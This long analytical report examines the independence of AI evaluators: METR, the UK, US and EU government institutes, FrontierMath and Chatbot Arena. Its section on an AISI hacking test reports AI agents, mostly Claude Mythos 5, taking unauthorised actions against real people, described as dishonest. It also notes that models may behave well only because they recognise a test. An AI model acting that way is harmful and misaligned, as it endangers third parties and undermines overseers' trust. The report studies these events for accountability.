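METR's criticisms would be stronger evidence of its independence if it had challenged Anthropic's main conclusion, but both times it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR may well have been right, but an evaluator that wanted to keep its access and reputation might also criticise the reasoning while endorsing the result. Published criticism is also little help in detecting a bias towards alarm, because an evaluator that exaggerates danger will criticise developers often.

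### How American auditors deal with family and former employers

METR has not always wanted to be compared to auditors. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and described its early work with them as informal pilots. But Amodei has since compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and governments are starting to rely on their findings, so it is fair to ask whether these evaluators would meet the rules for financial auditors.

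The main rule for auditors of public companies in the United States comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An audit firm loses its independence if a close relative of someone on the audit team holds an accounting role at the client, or a role with influence over its financial statements, such as a board seat, during the period under audit. Close relatives include spouses, live-in partners, parents, children and siblings. The rule also covers relatives of people who supervise the audit team, so Gyges is right that managers' relationships matter too.

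People who leave an audit client to join its audit firm may not take part in, or influence, the audit of any period when they worked for the client. There is no fixed waiting period, so someone who left in June can help audit the following year, but never the year in which they left.

A waiting period applies when auditors leave for senior jobs at a client. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, a firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or equivalent worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Auditors can take ordinary jobs at a client without disqualifying their old firm under this rule, but they must promptly tell the firm about any job talks with the client. The firm must then take them off the audit at once and review their work on it.

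No specific rule covers friends. The SEC applies a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. In 2016 it brought its first cases over close personal relationships between auditors and clients, and Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle them. One partner had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, and another had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. So Gyges is broadly right about dating, at least when the auditor is dating someone who matters to the audit.

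Ties that are not banned may still have to be disclosed. Audit firms must tell a client's audit committee, in writing, about relationships that could reasonably be thought to affect their independence. Investors do not normally see these disclosures. METR publishes its own, so in that respect it is more open than an audit firm.

### What would happen to the AI cases

These rules do not apply to AI evaluators, so they need some adapting. The nearest equivalent of influence over financial statements is influence over the model, its safeguards or the information the evaluator receives. With that change, the rules give roughly the following results.

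| Tie | Treatment under US audit rules |
|---|---|
| Spouse joins the foundation's board after the investigation | Finished work allowed, further work on OpenAI barred for that investigator |
| Evaluator in job talks with the developer | Barred from the team, with a review of earlier work |
| Developer's employee moves to an evaluator | Barred from assessing the period of their employment, probably disclosed afterwards |
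| Former consultant evaluates a model they worked on | Barred if they would be checking their own work, otherwise probably disclosed |
| Friendship with a developer's staff | Barred if very close to someone important to the assessment, disclosed if less close, ignored if casual |
| Offices in the same research centre | Probably ignored |
| Early adviser now works for a developer | Disclosed if the new role is senior, otherwise probably ignored |

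If METR's account of the timing is complete, the marriage is less of a problem for the August report than critics suggest. It matters more for future work, because OpenAI's foundation controls the company and METR is now an embedded assessor there. An audit firm in METR's position would have to keep the investigator involved away from that work.

The accountants' rule on former employees depends on dates, which works better for a company's annual accounts than for an AI model. An engineer who helped train a model may leave a year before the developer releases it. It would make more sense to bar evaluators from judging models and safeguards they worked on, whatever the release date.

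Medical journals rely more on disclosure. Bak-Coleman points out that *PNAS*, a leading American scientific journal, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the consultant's work on it would still count in 2026. The researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR would also have had to disclose the move, which the independence checklist for METR's report did not include. Some research institutions also require disclosures about family members. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, for example, must disclose the financial interests of a spouse or partner and dependent children.

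METR fell furthest short of audit practice in its handling of the job talks. Its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain, and it did disclose this one. But it could have avoided the conflict fairly easily by asking the evaluator to postpone the talks or leave the team. Losing one person would have been hard on a small team, which is a good reason to decide how to handle job talks before the work begins.

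The evaluators' own proposals focus on money and control. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluation organisations not be owned or governed by developers, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. The document covers personal ties only through a general request to disclose and reduce potential conflicts, so each organisation must decide which friendships and job offers are serious enough to count.

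### Opinions about AI risk

METR says openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world needs early warnings. A former engineer at an AI developer may believe just as firmly that ordinary engineering can handle the risks. Both have prior opinions, but neither necessarily gains anything from being right.

A prior opinion differs from a stake in the result because evidence should change the opinion. Suppose one evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and another thinks 5%. Both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the first evaluator should now think there is a 75% chance of danger, and the second about 14%. After five independent results of the same strength, their estimates should be much closer, at above 99% and about 93%.

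An evaluator's opinions have less influence as evidence accumulates, but a financial or personal stake does not fade in the same way. An evaluator who will lose a job offer by calling the model dangerous has as much reason to stay quiet after the fifth result as after the first. Opinions matter most when evidence is scarce or ambiguous, as it often is in assessments of catastrophic risk. They can also affect which evidence an evaluator collects. Someone who expects deception may search the logs until they find something that resembles it, while someone who expects honesty may stop after a quick look.

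On this view, sympathy with effective altruism is a possible source of bias but not by itself a conflict of interest. GAO's rules for government auditors are broader and treat strong political or ideological convictions as a threat to independence. Even under the narrower definition, an opinion can create a conflict if the evaluator has something to lose by abandoning it, such as a reputation built on a prediction, funding from donors who expect warnings, or standing in a social circle that would regard a reassuring report as a betrayal.

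Access can give evaluators a stake in alarming results as well as in lenient ones. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a hostile blog post about METR's work on an OpenAI model, objects to METR's conclusion that proper validation "requires deep access to internal systems". The post argues that presenting a familiar failure as new and invisible from outside helps to justify a permanent role for the evaluator. METR does benefit if people accept its conclusion. That is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it, because outsiders do miss things without internal access.

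Beliefs about AI risk can also make evaluators lenient. An evaluator who thinks Anthropic is the most careful developer may hesitate to publish something that would help a less careful rival. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* calls the whole approach lenient, because evaluators let development continue until someone proves that a particular system is dangerous. Its writer is more worried about AI than the evaluators are, while many White House officials are less worried. Criticism from both sides does not show that METR's position between them is right.

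Shared beliefs are a bigger problem for a field than for one evaluator. If five organisations with the same outlook examine the same ambiguous logs and agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five that began with different expectations. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. Replacing everyone connected to effective altruism with people who think the danger is exaggerated would create the same problem in the opposite direction.

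## Are government institutes independent?

A government institute has no model to sell and doesn't need a developer's fee or a foundation's grant to pay its staff, so it avoids most of the commercial conflicts that affect developers and outside evaluators. But it answers to a government with interests beyond accurate evaluation. Governments buy AI for their own offices, compete with other states, and hope AI companies will invest in their country. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, also have no legal power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model, so they need developers' goodwill, much as METR does.

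### Governments as promoters and customers

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for helping the British technology industry grow. In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's Claude models in public services. The agreement does not show that anyone pressured the testers. But AISI depends on ministers for its budget, and a minister who had just promised voters better services from Claude would not welcome a report that it is unsafe.

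CAISI has an explicit duty to promote American AI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes CAISI as the industry's main contact in government for testing and as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". This is a conflict of obligation, because CAISI must both measure AI systems accurately and promote American AI. It becomes a conflict of interest when an official's career depends on putting American leadership ahead of accuracy.

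The testers' ties to the White House have also grown closer. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still within the Commerce Department. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An order to change a finding might leave no record for Congress to demand if it came by phone rather than in writing.

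The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which wants Europeans to use more AI and European companies to build it. Most of the leading models the office might evaluate are American. The Commission could therefore be too harsh, to help European competitors, or too lenient, to avoid a trade dispute with Washington.

### Powers, money and access

The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

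*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) lists what the Commission could request under a draft regulation from March 2026, including access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the systems that run it, and anything the developer's own employees can see. Transluce, by comparison, says it has less access at OpenAI than an employee does. The Commission could also order a developer to switch off logs that would reveal how the Commission was testing the model. AISI has to negotiate for that protection. Without it, a developer could see the test questions and train its next model on them.

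In the United States, testing is voluntary. Through an executive order, the government asks companies for previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalised a framework for these tests in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether developers were following it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal for strengthening the order, objects to accepting AI's results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country was still relying on self-regulation after President Trump met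 the companies' chief executives in September. Bills before Congress would create a regulator with binding powers, but none has passed.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with individual developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In the same announcement, CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement essential. The renegotiation shows that a change of president can change what CAISI tests and on what terms, though it does not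 show that CAISI's measurements are biased.

A developer in a dispute with either institute could stop sharing its unreleased models. The institute could still test the developer's public models, but it could no longer find problems before release and would probably lose access to versions without safeguards. Refusing a government is riskier than refusing METR, however, because the government is also a customer and can write new laws. This gives AISI and CAISI some bargaining power that a nonprofit lacks.

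AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, while Congress set aside no more than $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. An institute with less money has more reason to accept computing power or technical advice from a developer.

AISI has more money but also runs joint programmes with the companies it tests. It lists research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI behave as intended, had £27 million by February 2026, of which OpenAI had pledged about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth. This money does not pay for AISI's tests, so it is a weaker tie than a fee. Still, the programme could lose one of its larger partners if AISI issued a harsh report on an OpenAI model.

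| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, through agreements with five developers | The Commission can demand it |
| What companies contribute | Models, joint research and money for grants | Models and joint research | The access that the law requires |
| Staff rules | Declarations of interests, and limits on later jobs | Criminal penalties for working on matters that affect one's finances | For outside experts, a 12-month look-back in the draft |
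| Detailed public reports | On American and Chinese models | Mainly on Chinese models | No duty to publish results in the draft |

CAISI's staff work under stricter personal rules than most outside evaluators. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take a substantial part in a matter that would affect their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company they are discussing a job with. If the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic had worked for CAISI, they would have had to leave the assessment or end the talks. British civil servants must declare relevant interests, and the government can restrict the jobs they take for up to two years after they leave.

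The EU's draft is weaker on the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint. The Commission only has to take into account whether an expert has had ownership, management or contractual links with a developer in the previous 12 months. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency looks back three years for employment in the drug industry, and that the draft does not require experts to declare their interests.

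Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Yet he recommends a temporary exemption for people who come straight from developers. Until August 2028, their past jobs would not count against them, but they could not have current ties to any developer. A campaign group has little reason to make that concession unless qualified people are scarce. The same shortage affects AISI, which had recruited leaders from DeepMind by early 2024.

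### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first prominent report on a foreign developer on September 30, 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The choice of subject was political, even if the measurements were not, because the White House had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models.

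| Subject | Finding | Limit of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | These were the areas with the largest gap |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less for similar performance | It rests on a single American model |
| Hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in its task | The summary leaves out the underlying rates |
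| Jailbreaks | The same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | It covers one common jailbreaking technique |
| Chinese state narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading ones | CAISI reported no equivalent test for American narratives |

A ratio can be hard to interpret without the underlying rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 60% versus 5%, which would rule DeepSeek out for most businesses, or 1.2% versus 0.1%, which might not. The jailbreak result is more useful because it includes both rates.

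Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evidence does not support the last claim, because CAISI tested only one Chinese company's models, while "foreign AI" also includes French and Canadian models.

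One critic, Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report a political attack presented as science and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the report as proof of Chinese spying. But the main security findings were about weak defences, which matter to a business whether or not DeepSeek intended them. The business is harmed either way if an attacker can make its AI agent send out company passwords.

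The test of state narratives is easier to criticize. It only checked for Chinese propaganda, so it was bound to make the Chinese models look worse. A fairer test would have included misleading claims that suit several governments. The headline on cost was also overstated, because the claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" was based on one cheaper American model.

The report's best defence is that outsiders can check much of it. CAISI named the models and used many public benchmarks, and anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models, so a badly wrong score would probably have come to light. Such checks protect readers from invented results on the public benchmarks, but not on the private ones, and they do not prevent a biased choice of tests.

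### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI answered some of these objections in its May 2026 evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran the model at DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

The report included a finding that was awkward for Lutnick's message. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI could have left this out if it only wanted to make American AI look good, so its inclusion is decent evidence that the institute's staff can still publish inconvenient numbers.

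CAISI's main conclusion was that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was level with models released two months before it. Each side's tests favoured its own country's models, but CAISI has a good explanation for the difference. V4 Pro did much worse on two tests whose questions were not public, and a model may do well on public questions because they were in its training data. Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot rerun them. One of the two, PortBench, was CAISI's own, so readers have to take more on trust for the results least favourable to DeepSeek.

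Committing to a set of tests in advance does not make the set neutral. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, although it used three mathematics benchmarks and only one for hacking. The effect shows up in a comparison of V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using the scores that CAISI published:

| Subject | Benchmarks | Average lead of Opus 4.6 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 14 |
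| Software engineering | 2 | 10.5 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | −0.5 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 17 |
| Mathematics | 3 | −2.7 |

Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points if each subject counts equally, but by only 4.8 if each benchmark does. CAISI used a more sophisticated statistical model than these averages, and weighting by subject is sensible because it keeps three similar mathematics tests from dominating the result. But an analyst who wanted a smaller gap could have defended weighting by benchmark just as easily.

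Other institutes' results are a useful check on CAISI's. In July 2026 AISI found that V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain has less at stake than the United States in a race between American and Chinese companies, and its institute also found a gap, though a smaller one. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because CAISI's eight months covers all five subjects and AISI's estimate covers only hacking. Later that month, the two institutes jointly reported that Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, trailed the best closed American models on hacking.

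### Which results the public sees

CAISI has not treated American models the same way. In November and December 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and AISI published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It seems not to have published a comparable report on an American model since it was renamed CAISI. Its reports on Chinese models use American ones as the standard for comparison.

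Publishing selectively can mislead the public even if every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests five American and five Chinese models and finds two serious flaws in each. If it tells the American developers about the flaws in their models privately but publishes the flaws in the Chinese models, the public will read about ten flaws in Chinese models and none in American ones.

Confidentiality is an innocent explanation for part of this. American developers share unreleased models with CAISI in confidence, and it would lose that access if it published whatever it found. It doesn't need DeepSeek's permission to test a model that anyone can download. But confidentiality does not explain the lack of reports on American models already on sale. CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 on hacking, software and science for the V4 Pro report, so it could have published a similar study of how easily attackers can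 hijack that model or use prompts to get past its safeguards.

AISI has criticised American companies by name even though it has only voluntary access to their models. In 2026, it published separate reports on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models had. OpenAI had joined the Alignment Project seven months earlier, so the money did not prevent AISI from publishing this finding.

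AISI does not publish everything either. It tells developers about weaknesses in their safeguards so they can fix them, and some of its work on companies' internal monitoring systems has appeared as general lessons. Outsiders have no full list of its tests, so they cannot work out what share of its unfavourable findings it publishes. The EU's draft regulation contains no duty to publish evaluation results, so the institute with the strongest power to obtain evidence could publish the least. Uuk recommends that the Commission release summaries with trade secrets removed.

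### The July 2026 test

On July 28, 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had been acting against real people and organisations, including a software project. Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic both investigated, and each was partly investigating itself, because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model.

AISI published its first account on August 4, a week after the discovery. In its *Incident Report*, AISI admitted to several mistakes and risky choices. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, but had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits. Some tasks contained errors that made them look impossible to solve by permitted means. The test was not monitored as it ran, and a general security alarm went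 off only on the fourth day of the activity. AISI also conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider its rules on internet access as models improved.

The report was candid, and more specific about AISI's own errors than about anyone else's. According to Out-Law, an accompanying 35-page technical report listed five possible contributing factors, including AISI's own choices. The Record reports that AISI then began scanning about 40,000 samples from past evaluations for similar behaviour, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted to limit the damage.

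AISI also praised itself in the report, calling itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and writing that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. Its purpose is to find dangerous behaviour, but it did not intend to do so by exposing strangers to agents. An institute whose budget depends on ministers taking AI risk seriously can benefit from an alarming incident even when the incident is partly its own fault.

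The choice of figures also affects how bad each model looks. AISI counted 17 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of more than eight to one. AISI explained that many of the actions belonged to a single long episode, so the share of runs with any unauthorised action is a better measure. That share was 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). The gap is still large, but one run is too few to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with confidence.

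Anthropic and AISI each published a longer analysis on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stated early on that AISI had enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off. Both facts are important, and AISI had already admitted them, but they also shift some responsibility away from the model. Anthropic had a part in the safeguards being off, since AISI could switch off the filters only because developers treat it as a trusted partner. But Anthropic did not use the test's flaws to excuse Mythos 5, and called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

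AISI (2026) concentrated on the model in its October analysis, having covered its own security in earlier publications. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence against a model even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Although this advice is convenient for an institute whose faulty test contributed to the behaviour, it is probably right, because the researchers reproduced the problem in simulated versions of the test and saw similar results in other companies' models.

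XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares Anthropic's and AISI's differing explanations of why newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, an explanation that suits a company selling those models. AISI could not rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test. AISI has less to gain from its explanation, because its reassuring results are less reliable if models can recognise its tests. This makes its caution somewhat more credible, though it does not prove Anthropic wrong.

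A third party could help settle such questions. AISI said in August that it intended to ask METR for an independent review, but it was still working out the scope, and the review had not appeared by late October. METR would be reviewing one of its own funders, so AISI should publish how much it pays METR along with the review. It could also ask a second reviewer that it does not fund.

Anthropic had already signed an agreement with METR to review four similar incidents in Anthropic's own tests, and had described the terms publicly. According to Anthropic, METR would have an initial eight weeks, access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. The company told the public more about its outside review than the government institute did.

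### The international network

Institutes in different countries could in principle correct each other's national biases. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has refocused on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. Governments with different policies can agree on measurement more easily than on safety, so the change may have helped hold the network together. But a government that wants rapid adoption may also prefer a network that measures what AI can do over one that warns about it.

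Joint testing helps more when the partners have different biases. Suppose CAISI overstates China's lag by four months and another institute overstates it by one. The average of their estimates will be two and a half months too high, which is better than CAISI's figure alone. If both overstate it by four months, the average will also be four months too high, and readers may trust it more because two governments signed it.

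The British and American institutes probably share some biases. Their governments are close allies, both treat China as a security concern, and both institutes rely on the same American developers for voluntary access. Their joint test of Kimi K3 therefore guards well against a technical mistake by one of them, but less well against a shared wish to see Chinese models lag behind. China is not a member of the network, but a test that included Kenya or Singapore, which have less at stake in the contest between American and Chinese developers, would be more convincing. It would also help if each institute published its own scores before agreeing on a joint conclusion, so that readers could see whether the results differed by country.

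The network's shared methods address part of the problem. They call for grading every model by the same rules and recording each change that evaluators make to a prompt and how it affected the score. An institute that followed them would find it hard to hide that it had taken more care with its own country's models than with a rival's. But the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, and leaves out attacks on safeguards, most tests of AI agents, and the interpretation of results. It would therefore largely not apply to CAISI's findings on jailbreaks and hijacking, or to Lutnick's claim about what they meant.

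## How independent are academics, benchmark makers and leaderboards?

Academics, benchmark makers and leaderboards can usually test a model without asking its developer, by buying access like any other customer. The developer cannot edit their findings or exclude these evaluators from the next round of official tests. But AI companies give many of them grants, free computing, data and jobs, and some of the best-known rankings come from businesses that sell services to the companies they rank.

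### Credits, careers and striking results

Running a benchmark on many models costs money, and developers and cloud companies often cover this with credits, an allowance of free use. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, several of which relied on credits. The team behind Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with credits from OpenAI, and several team members had ties to a model provider. The IrokoBench team had to combine five short-term sources of computing.

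When credits run out, the company that gave them decides whether to renew them. Adan and colleagues found that, by their measure, researchers who designed their own tests but ran them on other people's resources were at most partly independent. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

Career prospects can also affect independence. A doctoral student who tests a developer's models this year may apply for a job there next year, at several times a university salary. Some researchers advise companies while building tests. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam with the data company Scale AI in 2025. He has also advised Scale and xAI, whose models are tested on the exam. His pay was nominal, so any conflict would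 come more from loyalty or influence than from money.

Researchers without company ties still want attention. A paper that finds a famous benchmark broken will attract more readers than one that finds it sound. Benchmark makers also want low scores at launch, because a test that models already pass attracts little interest. Some keep only the questions that current models fail, which exaggerates later progress. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If the makers discard the 200 or so that it gets right on one attempt, it scores zero on the rest. A new model that is no better would score about 20% on those same questions.

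### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, mostly secret mathematics problems. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper around the same time, but most people learned of the support only in January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that contributors had not known about it.

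Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was funding the work, and it had not named the lab. OpenAI could see many of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

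In a fuller statement later that month, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was still preparing a held-out set of 50, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so OpenAI had announced its score before this safeguard existed.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the solutions, having them could have helped it choose between versions of a model, for example. There is no evidence that it used them this way. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, a smaller share than in OpenAI's own test in December. The difference does not prove misuse, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power or used a different set of problems.

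Epoch can use its held-out set of 50 problems to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the problems whose solutions its developer has seen. But a set that small can reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves about half the problems, the gap between its scores on the two sets has to reach roughly 15 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

Epoch now describes OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark and lists its paid work for other developers. More importantly, it promised to tell future contributors at the outset who is paying and who will see their work, so a mathematician who does not want to help OpenAI can refuse before writing a problem. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models. People who write hard tests well can also write good training material, so developers will often be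 their best-paying customers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from their match results. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to be preferred about 64% of the time.

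*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million head-to-head contests on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large developers had tested many versions of their models under code names and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 if the vision leaderboard is included. Google tested ten. The researchers found no academic lab that had tested versions this way.

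A developer that can pick the best of many scores, such as those from several runs, gains from luck. Estimates of how much it gains vary widely.

| Comparison | Advantage in points | Expected win rate | Limit of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of 10 private versions | About 100 | 64% | Depends on how much the versions are assumed to vary |
| Simulation of 20 private versions | About 50 | 57% | The same |
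| Two identical copies of one model | 17 | 52% | Within the margin of error |
| Two different versions of one model | 38 | 55% | Includes any real difference in quality |
| Arena's own estimate for 50 tests | About 11 | 52% | Assumes 3,000 votes |

The two simulated figures come from the same paper, but they cannot both be right under the same assumptions, since more versions should give a bigger advantage. The 100-point figure deserves little weight. Arena objected that the figure's size came from a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily.

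Arena also replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. They did, but this does not address the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher-scoring of two identical entries benefits from this random variation. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins in that test were about 21 points either way, roughly twice what Arena's estimate implies, so an 11-point advantage is plausible for models with many votes but too low for models with few.

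Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every request that Arena's users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 30% between them. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people.

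According to Arena, its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could use it. The researchers called private testing an unstated policy and wrote that they had learned of it while talking to Arena. Even if everyone knew the rule, it would mostly help companies that can afford to build 27 versions. Arena also objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. This disagreement was mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

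The critics had an interest of their own, because many of them, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere. Cohere competes with the companies they criticised and thought Arena was showing Cohere's models too rarely. The critics disclosed this, and also that they had submitted the identical copies without telling Arena. Their co-authors included academics at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Readers can check much of the work against Arena's public data, but some of it relied on private records from Cohere.

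The Llama 4 release had already damaged trust in the leaderboard. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, but Meta offered a different version for download, which later ranked around 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison was also disappointed by Arena's response to the paper. Arena stressed that it published only the released model's score, but Willison's complaint was about the unpublished scores, which would have shown how well a developer's models usually perform as well as how well its best attempt did.

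### Arena's customers and its current rules

Arena's conflict of interest has grown since that dispute. It earned nothing in its first two and a half years, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, and became a company only in April 2025. That September, it began selling detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses. The Next Web (2026) reported that by June 2026 the service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Customers pay for what they use, so a dissatisfied one could cut its spending quickly.

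Arena's investors also have interests in the ranking. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led its October funding round, which valued it at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed had led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. The University of California's investment arm also owns part of Arena. Arena offers academics up to $50,000 per project to study evaluation, including existing methods, so future critics of the leaderboard could be receiving funding from Arena.

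None of this shows that anyone can buy a higher rank. Votes come from the public, and Arena has released its ranking code and some of its data. The weaker points are Arena's own decisions, such as which models to show more often and what to share with developers. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its current rules, which adopt only some of what Singh and colleagues wanted.

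| Requested change | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score | Arena shares scores of unreleased models privately, and developers can withdraw a model |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such quota |
| Show models more often when their ranks are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for "overall user experience" |
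| List every retired model | A public list |

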